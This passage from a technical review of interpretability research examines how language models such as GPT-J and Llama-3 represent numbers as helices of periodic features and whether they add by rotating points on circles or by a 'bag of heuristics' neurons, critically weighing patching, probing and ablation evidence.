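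They then filtered components with short or long periods out of the attention and MLP layers' contributions to the answer's logits. The model's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1% without short periods (about 10 or less) and to 5.9% without long ones. When long periods were removed from the MLP outputs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the ones digit right. When short periods were removed from the attention outputs, it missed by less than 6. This test examines how the model represents the answer, but the results fit the idea that long periods encode a number's approximate size and short periods encode the exact remainder.

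### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the circles with a line. In GPT-J's vectors after the first layer, they found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found that the direction in which the vectors varied most followed an almost straight line from 0 to 99, then broke at 100. They added a circle with period 100, partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The fit has four steps:

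1. Collect the vector h(a) at the first operand's token for every number a from 0 to 99, at a chosen layer. The second operand comes later in the prompt, so it can't affect this vector.
2. Reduce each vector from 4,096 dimensions to 100 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. There are only 100 distinct vectors, so this step loses nothing.
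3. Use linear regression to find the matrix C that comes closest to satisfying PCA(h(a)) = C·B(a) for all the numbers at once, where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.
4. Reverse the PCA to turn each prediction back into a full-sized vector.

For 36, the list of inputs to the regression is

B(36) = [36, 1, 0, 0.309, 0.951, −0.809, −0.588, −0.637, 0.771]

The first entry is the line, and the other eight are the cosine and sine for each period in turn. A circle needs both values because one alone is ambiguous: on the circle with period 10, numbers ending in 4 and 6 have the same cosine, −0.809, and only the sine separates them. Four circles and a line therefore take 2×4 + 1 = 9 coefficients for each of the 100 dimensions. (For whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, so only eight of them do any work.)

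The line would stretch a single circle into an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. The representation here has four circles that all share one axis, which makes it a generalized helix.

### Testing whether the model uses the helix

A close fit shows only that the helix describes the vectors. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, but inserted the vector the helix predicts for a number instead of the model's own vector.

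They compared the helix with the full original vector, the circles without the line, a polynomial (a, a², …, a⁹) and the first nine PCA components of the original vector. The PCA baseline is demanding because it starts from the model's real vector for 36, while the helix receives only the number. The table shows the average rise in the right answer's logit in GPT-J, at the best layer for each method:

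| Task | Full vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full vector's effect, more than any other approximation. PCA does better on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation is the most informative failure because its answer is just a. If the helix fully represented the number, it should do well here, but it recovers only 68% of the effect. The vector must contain something else that helps the model repeat a number, perhaps the identity of the token.

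The line is also the least well-supported part of the helix. Removing it lowers performance on addition by only 0.38. This may be partly because the line overlaps with the sine of the period-100 circle, so the circle already represents much of the information about a two-digit number's size.

Several checks support the result for addition. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers beat PCA on the other 20%. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect, so its nine coefficients aren't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The patching results also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, all these checks covered only numbers below 100, and the break at 100 suggests that GPT-J encodes three-digit numbers differently.

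### Similar codes in different model families

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe for numbers up to 999 that uses waves of many periods. It gives every number a fixed list of sines and cosines, learns how embeddings relate to these lists, and picks the number whose list matches best. On numbers it had not seen in training, the probe was almost perfectly accurate for most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, and it consistently beat linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. So the vectors did contain the exact value, and the failure to read a whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions came from the choice of probe.

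OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, and the probe did badly, but the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require wave-like embeddings. The probe used only embeddings, so later layers could still build a periodic code.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. The 63 strongest frequencies were identical in every pair of models. The perfect agreement is weaker evidence because they chose 63 as the highest cutoff that produced it, but random word pieces showed no such agreement. When the models read ordinary sentences about medicine, cooking and other subjects, an improved wave probe also recovered the numbers from the middle layers, usually with over 90% accuracy.

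In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. Since most studies of arithmetic use prompts like "36+59=", their probes may not be reliable on numbers in a news story.

### Periodic patterns that mislead

A peak in the Fourier spectrum doesn't guarantee that a model can use the corresponding remainder. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show why with a formula that places every number on a line:

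e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋

Here ⌊n/10⌋ is n divided by 10 and rounded down. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers up to 999 that end in 6 fall between 30 and 33, and those that end in 7 start at 35, so a linear probe can easily read the last digit. With B = 31, the number 41 lands between 37 and 38, numbers with different last digits are mixed all along the line, and the best linear probe does barely better than chance. The peak at period 10 is exactly the same in both cases, because it depends on how far apart the averages for each last digit are, not on how widely the individual numbers scatter around those averages.

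Trained networks can also have a period-10 peak without embeddings from which a linear probe can read remainders modulo 10. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They measured how well linear probes could read remainders from the embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance despite having a larger period-10 peak. Even a count of how often each number appeared in the training text had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

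The spectrum can also depend on the set of numbers analysed. When Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, the period-2 peak in GPT-J disappeared. They still kept period 2 in the helix because it mattered in their patching tests.

A clear circle in a model's representations may also have little to do with the calculation. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. The addition step uses the same base-10 features as ordinary addition. When they patched the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually answered 14 or 114, and never answered with a month.

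### Why models converge on these codes

Fu and colleagues compare the similarities between models to convergent evolution, where unrelated species develop the same trait under similar pressures. They distinguish the peaks from the remainders that a linear probe can read, because the two have different causes.

The peaks need only the frequencies of numbers in text. Presumably these frequencies are periodic because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours. When the researchers replaced every number in the training data with a random one, drawn so as to preserve the overall frequencies, the peaks survived but the probes fell to chance. Readable remainders come from the company that numbers keep. The table shows how the transformer's score modulo 10 changed as they removed parts of this information:

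| Change to the training | Score for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number able to see another | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers moved into unrelated text | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the same frequencies | chance |

Architecture and optimizer (the rule for updating the weights during training) also matter. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39. Using the optimizer Muon instead of the more common AdamW raised the transformer's score from 72.1 to 85.4 but lowered that of Mamba-2, a different architecture, from 80.1 to 76.7.

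For models trained only on addition, the tokenizer was decisive. Fu and colleagues gave one model six-digit sums with numbers in three-digit tokens, as in Llama 3, and another the same task with most numbers as single tokens. Only the first developed the usual peaks and readable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With three-digit tokens, each output token of a long sum is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

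so the model has to learn remainders. With a single token for the whole number, nothing forces it to, and the code can depend on the optimizer and the random starting weights. The base of the number system determined the periods: training in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

Pretraining can give a model this code before it learns to add. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random weights, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave the model pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

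Larger pretrained models share the main periods but also have others. Fu and colleagues could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from eight models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Llama-3-8B also scored 99.8 for remainders modulo 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 modulo 7 and 92.0 modulo 9. A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 has no circle for remainders modulo 3, 7 or 9.

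## Testing whether the model adds by rotating numbers on circles

If a model stores numbers as points on circles, it could add two numbers by turning one point by the other's angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add this way. They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained only to add remainders.

For 36+59, the angles add up to 180° on the circle with period 10, which is the position of 5, and to 342° on the circle with period 100, which is the position of 95.

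However, the model stores cosines and sines, not angles. Adding the two stored points for period 10 gives

(−0.809, −0.588) + (0.809, −0.588) = (0, −1.176)

This vector points to 270°, halfway between the operands, where a last digit of 7.5 would be. Getting to 180° takes the angle-addition identities:

cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

With α = 216° and β = 324°, cos(α + β) = −0.655 − 0.345 = −1 and sin(α + β) = −0.476 + 0.476 = 0. These are the coordinates of the point at 180°.

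Every term multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other, and adding a function of one operand to a function of the other cannot replace these products. Any such sum would give the same total for 0+0 and 5+5 as for 0+5 and 5+0, because both pairs of problems use 0 and 5 once on each side of the plus sign. But the cosines total 2 for the first pair, whose answers end in 0, and −2 for the second, whose answers end in 5.

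Bringing both operands to "=" and adding them there is therefore not enough. An ordinary MLP can supply the products indirectly, by squaring sums. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a construction based on

cos(α+β) = ½ [(cos α + cos β)² − (sin α + sin β)² − (cos 2α + cos 2β)]

Eight neurons of a common type can approximate each square to within 1/49, after rescaling. For our example, the right-hand side is ½(0 − 1.382 − 0.618) = −1, as expected. Doubling an angle on the circle with period 10 gives the angle on the circle with period 5, which the helix already contains.

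### From the circles to an answer

The model must then turn the rotated points into logits. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of a small transformer, describes a read-out in which each candidate answer c gets

logit(c) ≈ Σ A(T) cos(2π(a+b−c)/T)

where the sum runs over the periods and A(T) is the weight of each one. The table applies this formula to 36+59 with the helix's four periods and equal weights:

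| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Among the two-digit candidates, the runner-up is 85, which is off by 10. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, but a model that stored the tens digit separately would make the same error if it got that digit wrong by one.

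The last row is a bigger problem because all four periods divide 100. This puts 95 and 195 at the same point on every circle, and sums of two-digit numbers go up to 198. The helix's line could separate them, and it needs no multiplication because sizes add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many late neurons raise and lower the logits of candidate answers with a period of 200. They suggest that this period may distinguish answers below 100 from those above.

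### Four stages in GPT-J

They worked out the details in GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's. In their account, the calculation has four stages:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to "=".
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum, with some help from attention.
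4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

The patching tests on single numbers support stage 1. To test the later stages, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector at "=" with a helix fitted to a+b. At some layers, this nine-coefficient helix restored the right answer better than 27 principal components of the real vector did. They take this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But the result shows only that the models represent the answer as a helix, which a memorized table of sums could also output. The case for rotation therefore depends on how the models compute the helix.

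They compared two measurements to distinguish components that build intermediate results from components that output the answer. Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the answer's logit, including its effect through later components. Path patching measures only the direct effect, which goes straight from the component to the logits. A component that prepares an intermediate result should have a large total effect and a small direct one.

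GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching 17 of them achieved 80% of the effect of patching them all. The researchers kept 20 and sorted them by how direct their effects were and which helices could reproduce their outputs:

| Number of heads | Layers | Main source of information | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9–14, with one each in 16 and 18 | the operands | the operands' helices, mostly for later MLPs |
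| 4 | 15–18 | the operands and "=" | the helices of both operands and the sum, for later components |
| 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | "=" | the sum's helix, directly to the logits |

They then replaced the heads' outputs with fitted helices and restricted the first and last groups to their assigned roles. This kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 real heads. Forcing the four mixed heads into one role or the other still kept about 70%. So the sorting describes the heads fairly well, and only the four mixed heads might help build the sum. The first group's layers also agree with the transfer window of layers 9 to 16 that Mamidanna and colleagues found by a different method.

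Most of the computation happens in the MLPs. Patching just 11 of the 28, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, was enough to produce 95% of the effect of patching all of them. Up to layer 18, the sum's helix reproduced a growing share of each MLP's effect, and most of that effect was indirect. At layer 19, the helix began to fit less well and the direct effects grew. We would expect this pattern if the earlier MLPs build the sum and the later ones convert it into an answer.

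Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined individual neurons. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect and kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons. With all the others fixed at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. They then fitted a formula to each neuron's preactivation, which is the weighted sum of its inputs before the neuron applies its nonlinear function:

N(a,b) = Σ [c(t)·t + Σ c(T,t) cos(2π(t − d(T,t))/T)]

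The outer sum runs over t = a, b and a+b, and the inner sum runs over the four periods. Each neuron's fit has 27 adjustable numbers. Running the model on the fitted preactivations gave about 75% of the performance of running it on the real ones. The terms in a and b mattered most in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in a+b mattered most from layer 19 on.

This is good evidence that the neurons take their input from helices, and it puts the change from operands to sum in roughly the right place. But it can't show the rotation itself, because a preactivation is only a weighted sum of what is already in the residual stream. If it contains a term in a+b, some earlier component has already combined the operands. The multiplication needed for rotation would have to happen after the preactivation, in the nonlinear function and the sum over many neurons' outputs.

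### A different division of labour in GPT-2-XL

Attention seems to play a larger part in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues studied. They trained the model on sums of numbers up to 260 in five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the logit lens often showed a number within 10 of the right answer but rarely the answer itself. For the prompt about 15 and 93, whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, while attention in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainders as 108 modulo 5 and 10.

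They also filtered long or short periods out of attention and the MLPs separately. The table shows the accuracy that remained, compared with 99.7% for the intact model:

| Filtered outputs | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, using long periods (low frequencies), while attention mainly works out its remainders, using short periods (high frequencies). The bottom row suggests that the division is less clear-cut. Removing short periods from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 points if attention still has them, but by 51 points if attention has already lost them. So the MLPs also supply short periods, which can partly make up for their loss from attention.

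This need not contradict the account of GPT-J, where the MLPs do the calculation. The filters show which components' outputs the model depends on, not where the remainders are first computed. In GPT-J, five late heads send the sum's helix to the logits, but they get it from earlier MLPs. Late attention layers in GPT-2-XL might do the same. Or they might compute part of the result themselves, because an attention head multiplies the information it copies by weights that depend on the tokens. Path patching from the MLPs into those attention layers would help distinguish these possibilities.

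Zhou and colleagues also tested what pretraining contributes. When they trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, with no Fourier peaks in its number embeddings or its layers' outputs. Its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one, as expected if the model computes the answer's approximate size but not its exact remainder. A transformer can therefore learn to add quite well without circles. GPT-2-small reached 54% accuracy from random weights and 100% with frozen pretrained number embeddings. All its other weights still started at random, so the improvement must have come from the embeddings.

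That ingredient might not be the Fourier peaks, since pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers. Fu and colleagues later fine-tuned two of their pretrained models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on ordinary text, which had both the peaks and readable remainders, learned markedly faster than the one trained on randomized numbers, which had only the peaks. This suggests that the ingredient is readable remainders rather than peaks alone, although the ordinary text could also have taught the model other useful things about numbers.

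### Looking for the multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge they could not isolate the trigonometric products in GPT-J. They have evidence for the input helices and the output helix, but they only hypothesize that the model uses the trigonometric identity to compute the output from the inputs.

According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a direct demonstration must show that the network takes one factor from each operand and combines them into the product terms of the identity. In a small image-generating model trained on modular arithmetic, the study found the separate factors in attention and the products in the feed-forward layer, the equivalent of an MLP.

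The closest evidence from a large language model comes from Feucht and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1-8B. In its gated MLPs, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. If one sum depended on 36 and the other on 59, the neuron would multiply the operands' values almost directly.

To find the relevant neurons, Feucht and colleagues searched the vector at "=" after layer 18 for a small set of directions that determined the answer. When they copied the values along 16 directions from one sum into another, the model gave the first sum's answer 96.6% of the time. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, had output vectors that lay largely along these directions. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 24.1%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only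 to 86.4%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's outputs lie on the circle with the same period. For example, when the model works out the time four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-5 group add up to an arrow that points roughly to 2, the remainder of 22 modulo 5. This shows more than a good fit would, because it identifies the neurons that jointly produce the angle of the sum.

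This still doesn't settle how the neurons do it. In the clock-time task, 17 of the 28 neurons have the convenient arrangement in which the two weighted sums depend mainly on different operands. One of these neurons responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5 through its first sum, and to waits of 1, 6 or 11 hours through its second. In plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both operands in both sums. Multiplying two mixtures produces the required cross terms, but also unwanted terms such as cos²α, which other neurons would have to cancel.

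Researchers could test this by expanding each neuron's output into such terms and adding them up over a group. If the group performs a rotation, the unwanted terms should nearly cancel, leaving cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Removing only those products should then destroy the remainder for that period but not for the others. Another test would turn an operand's point by half a step, which is 18° on the circle with period 10. If the model rotates, the sum's point should turn by the same angle, whatever the other operand is. There would be no reason to expect such a smooth response if the model had only memorized combinations of whole numbers.

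The claim that this model gets its answer from the circles also needs more evidence. Feucht and colleagues tried to set the answer by moving the points on the circles after layer 18. They had to make the new values ten times as large as the originals, and success on month questions varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Later layers evidently use other information as well.

### Models and numbers that need something more

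The helix of the sum also works less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, even though the helix for a single operand has a strong effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the gated MLPs allow a modified algorithm. A simpler possibility is that the fit has too few circles, since the neurons in layer 18 also use periods 20 and 50. The helix's fixed directions may be another weakness, since *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* found that in the later layers of the closely related Llama-3-8B, the direction for a given digit changes with the neighbouring digits. One could test both changes by refitting the helix with six periods and context-dependent directions, then patching it in on unseen sums. If this didn't close the gap, the model would probably be using something besides circles.

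Models that read single digits need at least one extra step. Gemma 2 9B receives 36 as 3 and 6, so no single token has the angle for 36, which is 129.6°. The model could first combine the digits into a whole number, or it could add each column on its own circle. In the tens column, 3 and 5 lie at 108° and 180°, which add up to 288°, the angle for 8. The first digit of the answer is 9, so the model must add another 36° for the carry from the ones column. The Clock algorithm for whole numbers has no such step.

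Baeumel and colleagues also found neurons specific to digit positions in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the column version plausible. One could test it by comparing 36+59 with 36+53, which have the same tens digits, but only the first sum carries. If the column version is right, patching the carry from one prompt into the other should rotate the point for the tens digit by exactly one step. Finding a circle with period 100 at the token 6, and showing that changing it changes the answer, would instead support the whole-number version.

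How models add larger numbers is still an open problem, even for models that represent each number as a single token. GPT-J's number vectors have a break at 100, so extending the Clock account to three-digit numbers would require a new fit for the vectors above 100 and the same patching tests on sums such as 236+359.

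## Classifying the neurons that raise the right answer: the "bag of heuristics"

The evidence for rotation comes mostly from fitted formulas and groups of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues instead examined the late MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B individually, recording which problems activate each neuron and which answers its output promotes. They concluded that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the logits of answers that fit it. They consider this neither a robust algorithm nor a memorized table of answers.

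### Choosing the neurons

They patched individual neurons at the final position in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers and ranked them by the same probability score they had used for attention heads. Keeping the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and setting the rest to their averages was enough for high faithfulness.

Each operator has its own list of 3,200 neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to one operator. That figure seems too high. It apparently comes from an average overlap of 54% between two operators' lists, measured as the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each list, so on average at most about 30% of an operator's neurons can be unique to it.

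### From an activity map to a label

The classification takes five steps, which a reader could repeat on any open model that has single tokens for whole numbers:

1. Rank the neurons by patching and keep the top 200 in each late layer.
2. Run the model on every valid pair of operands from 0 to 300 and record the neuron's activity at "=". This gives a grid A(a,b).
3. Apply the unembedding matrix to the neuron's output vector. This gives a logit L(r) for every number r, which is large if the neuron favours r as an answer.
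4. Multiply the two: S(a,b) = A(a,b) × L(answer to a and b). This is the neuron's support for the right answer to each problem.
5. Compare S with each heuristic on a list. If a heuristic covers k problems, take the k problems with the highest S and count how many the heuristic covers. The neuron gets the label if the share is at least 0.6.

A neuron can get several labels. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list after looking at many activity grids, and it has five types:

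| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result has a given remainder after division by 2–9, 11, 13 or 15 | Products divisible by 13 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | a − a, where the output favours 0 |
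| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its output raises the logits of matching answers. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, for example on whether the first operand is between 0 and 50, and its output often passes information to later layers without raising the logit of any sensible answer. They classify indirect heuristics from the activity grid alone, skipping steps 3 and 4.

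The procedure labelled 91% of the top neurons. How much a label means depends on the heuristic, because the threshold is always 0.6 while the overlap expected by chance varies widely. With operands up to 300, there are 45,451 subtractions with a result of at least 0, and 4,216 of them have results from 150 to 180. A neuron with no preference would score about 0.09 on the heuristic for that range, so a score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a preference. But half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so a score of 0.6 on the heuristic for even first operands is only slightly better than chance. About three-quarters of products are even, so a multiplication neuron that ignored parity would still be labelled a detector of even results.

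The list is also long, with 83 categories for remainders alone for each operand and for the result, so every neuron has many chances to match one. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the 0.6 rule to addition in the same model with a much shorter list, which had one category for each possible digit in each place of the result. Only 66 of the 320 most important neurons got a label. But setting all 320 to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect.

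A label can be correct but too broad. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "multiple of 8", but the ten numbers its output promotes most are all multiples of 16, and nine are multiples of 32.

### How small contributions add up to 158

Nikankin and colleagues' main example is 226−68=158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of numbers in that range. This is little help in choosing between 158 and 159, but other neurons respond to other properties of the problem. If we ignore the rescaling before the unembedding, the late neurons together contribute

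logit(158) ≈ Σ A(226,68) × L(158)

where the sum runs over the neurons. To see how this can single out one answer, suppose that four groups of neurons each add one unit to every answer that fits their pattern:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Even | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
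| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four patterns, though no single group of neurons is enough to determine the answer. If we removed the neurons for even numbers, 158 would tie with 153. In the real model, the neurons' contributions vary in size and many more patterns overlap, so another group might still break the tie.

### Removing heuristics

The first ablation tested one heuristic at a time. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero, then compared 100 problems that fit the heuristic with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on the others. They suggest that accuracy on the matching problems did not fall to zero because some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their label, and because other heuristics also contribute to every problem.

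For each problem, the second ablation removed the neurons with the highest scores for the heuristics that fit the problem's operands and answer. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random neurons whose heuristics did not fit. The result held in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with larger effects in the two Llama models.

So the labels do predict which neurons a problem depends on. But step 4 already selects neurons for direct heuristics by how much they support the right answer, and removing strong supporters of an answer should hurt performance under almost any theory of how the model adds. A stricter control would remove neurons that support the answer equally strongly but have labels that don't fit the problem.

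In a more demanding intervention, Du and colleagues tried to make the model produce a particular wrong answer. They trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the sum from the 320 neurons and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit value. To change a final 6 to a final 7, for example, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activity on sums ending in 7. Across all pairs of digits, these edits worked 81.4% of the time for the ones digit and 68.1% for the tens digit.

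Success depended on the starting and target digits. Turning a final 9 into a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, but turning a 9 into a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. If we place the ten digits on a circle, the hardest starting digit for each target is directly opposite it or one step from the opposite point. If each digit had its own independent group of neurons, we would have no reason to expect this pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that it may be related to the helix, but they did not test this.

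### Why some answers are wrong

Llama-3-8B correctly answers 97% of these additions, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few heuristics might apply to a problem, or those that apply might give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

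The prompts that the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against a shortage of heuristics as the cause of the errors. But the heuristic neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on these prompts. Some neurons may have been less active than expected from their labels, and others may have had output vectors that favoured the right answer only weakly.

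This narrows down the cause but does not explain particular errors. A model answers wrongly whenever another token gets a higher logit than the right answer, so we would expect weaker support for the right answer under any account. To explain why the model answers 148 instead of 158, we also need to know which neurons raised 148. One could measure each neuron's contribution to the difference between the two logits and check whether the labels predict the error.

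### The heuristics during training

Nikankin and colleagues used public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to trace the heuristics through training. They examined a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristics formed gradually during training, as more and more neurons took on the label they have in the finished model. At the intermediate checkpoints, these neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to performance. Other heuristic neurons contributed less and later fell out of use.

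They also repeated the second ablation at each checkpoint, using 50 correctly solved problems per operator. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time. Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not rely on a separate algorithm earlier in training.

It is good evidence against an algorithm that bypasses these neurons, but an algorithm that runs through them would fail in the same way. Pythia-6.9B is also a weak test case, because even the finished model solves only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions. It solves 75% of the divisions, but half of the valid division problems have the answer 0. The training history therefore covers the problems that a model bad at arithmetic happens to solve, and a model that learns to add reliably may develop differently.

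### Symbols, word problems and code

If these neurons respond to numbers rather than to a prompt format, they should matter equally for "36+59=", a word problem and a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues, whose repairs of failed problems were described earlier, ranked neurons separately for each format in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used a gradient approximation to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then patched each one to choose the final 200.

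The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as more neurons were included, so the most important neurons were also the most widely shared. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them sharply reduced it. Keeping or removing random sets of the same size had neither effect.

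Naganna and colleagues then labelled the shared neurons in each format, using the same 0.6 rule but grouping the labels into broad families, such as "result range" and "operand remainder". In Llama-3-8B, on average, only 30.6% of these neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats. The share was 53.9% for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operators.

Most neurons have several labels, so partial agreement is more common. For addition, the average overlap between a neuron's families in two formats was 0.70, compared with 0.32 with labels shuffled among neurons. For multiplication, it was 0.76, but shuffled labels gave 0.57, probably because some labels fit many neurons.

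The evidence that the formats share neurons is therefore stronger than the evidence that each neuron follows the same rule in every format. Some labels may change only because a score moves from 0.61 to 0.59. But a neuron might also respond to a mix of numerical properties and wording, and then a label such as "result from 150 to 180" would describe its behaviour in only one kind of prompt.

### Many simple neurons can still form an algorithm

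An MLP layer adds up the outputs of its neurons, whatever it computes. Even if each neuron is simple, that doesn't show how the neurons work together.

Small networks that add remainders provide a counterexample to the step from simple neurons to no algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn to compute (a+b) mod n. In their model of a typical first-layer neuron, the input is

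cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

and the effect on the logit of each candidate answer k is proportional to the neuron's activity times

cos(2πf(k − s − t)/n)

Here f is the neuron's frequency, and s and t are the operand values that activate it most. If f is 1, the neuron is most active when a is near s and b is near t, and it favours answers near s+t. Someone labelling this neuron in isolation would reasonably call it a heuristic.

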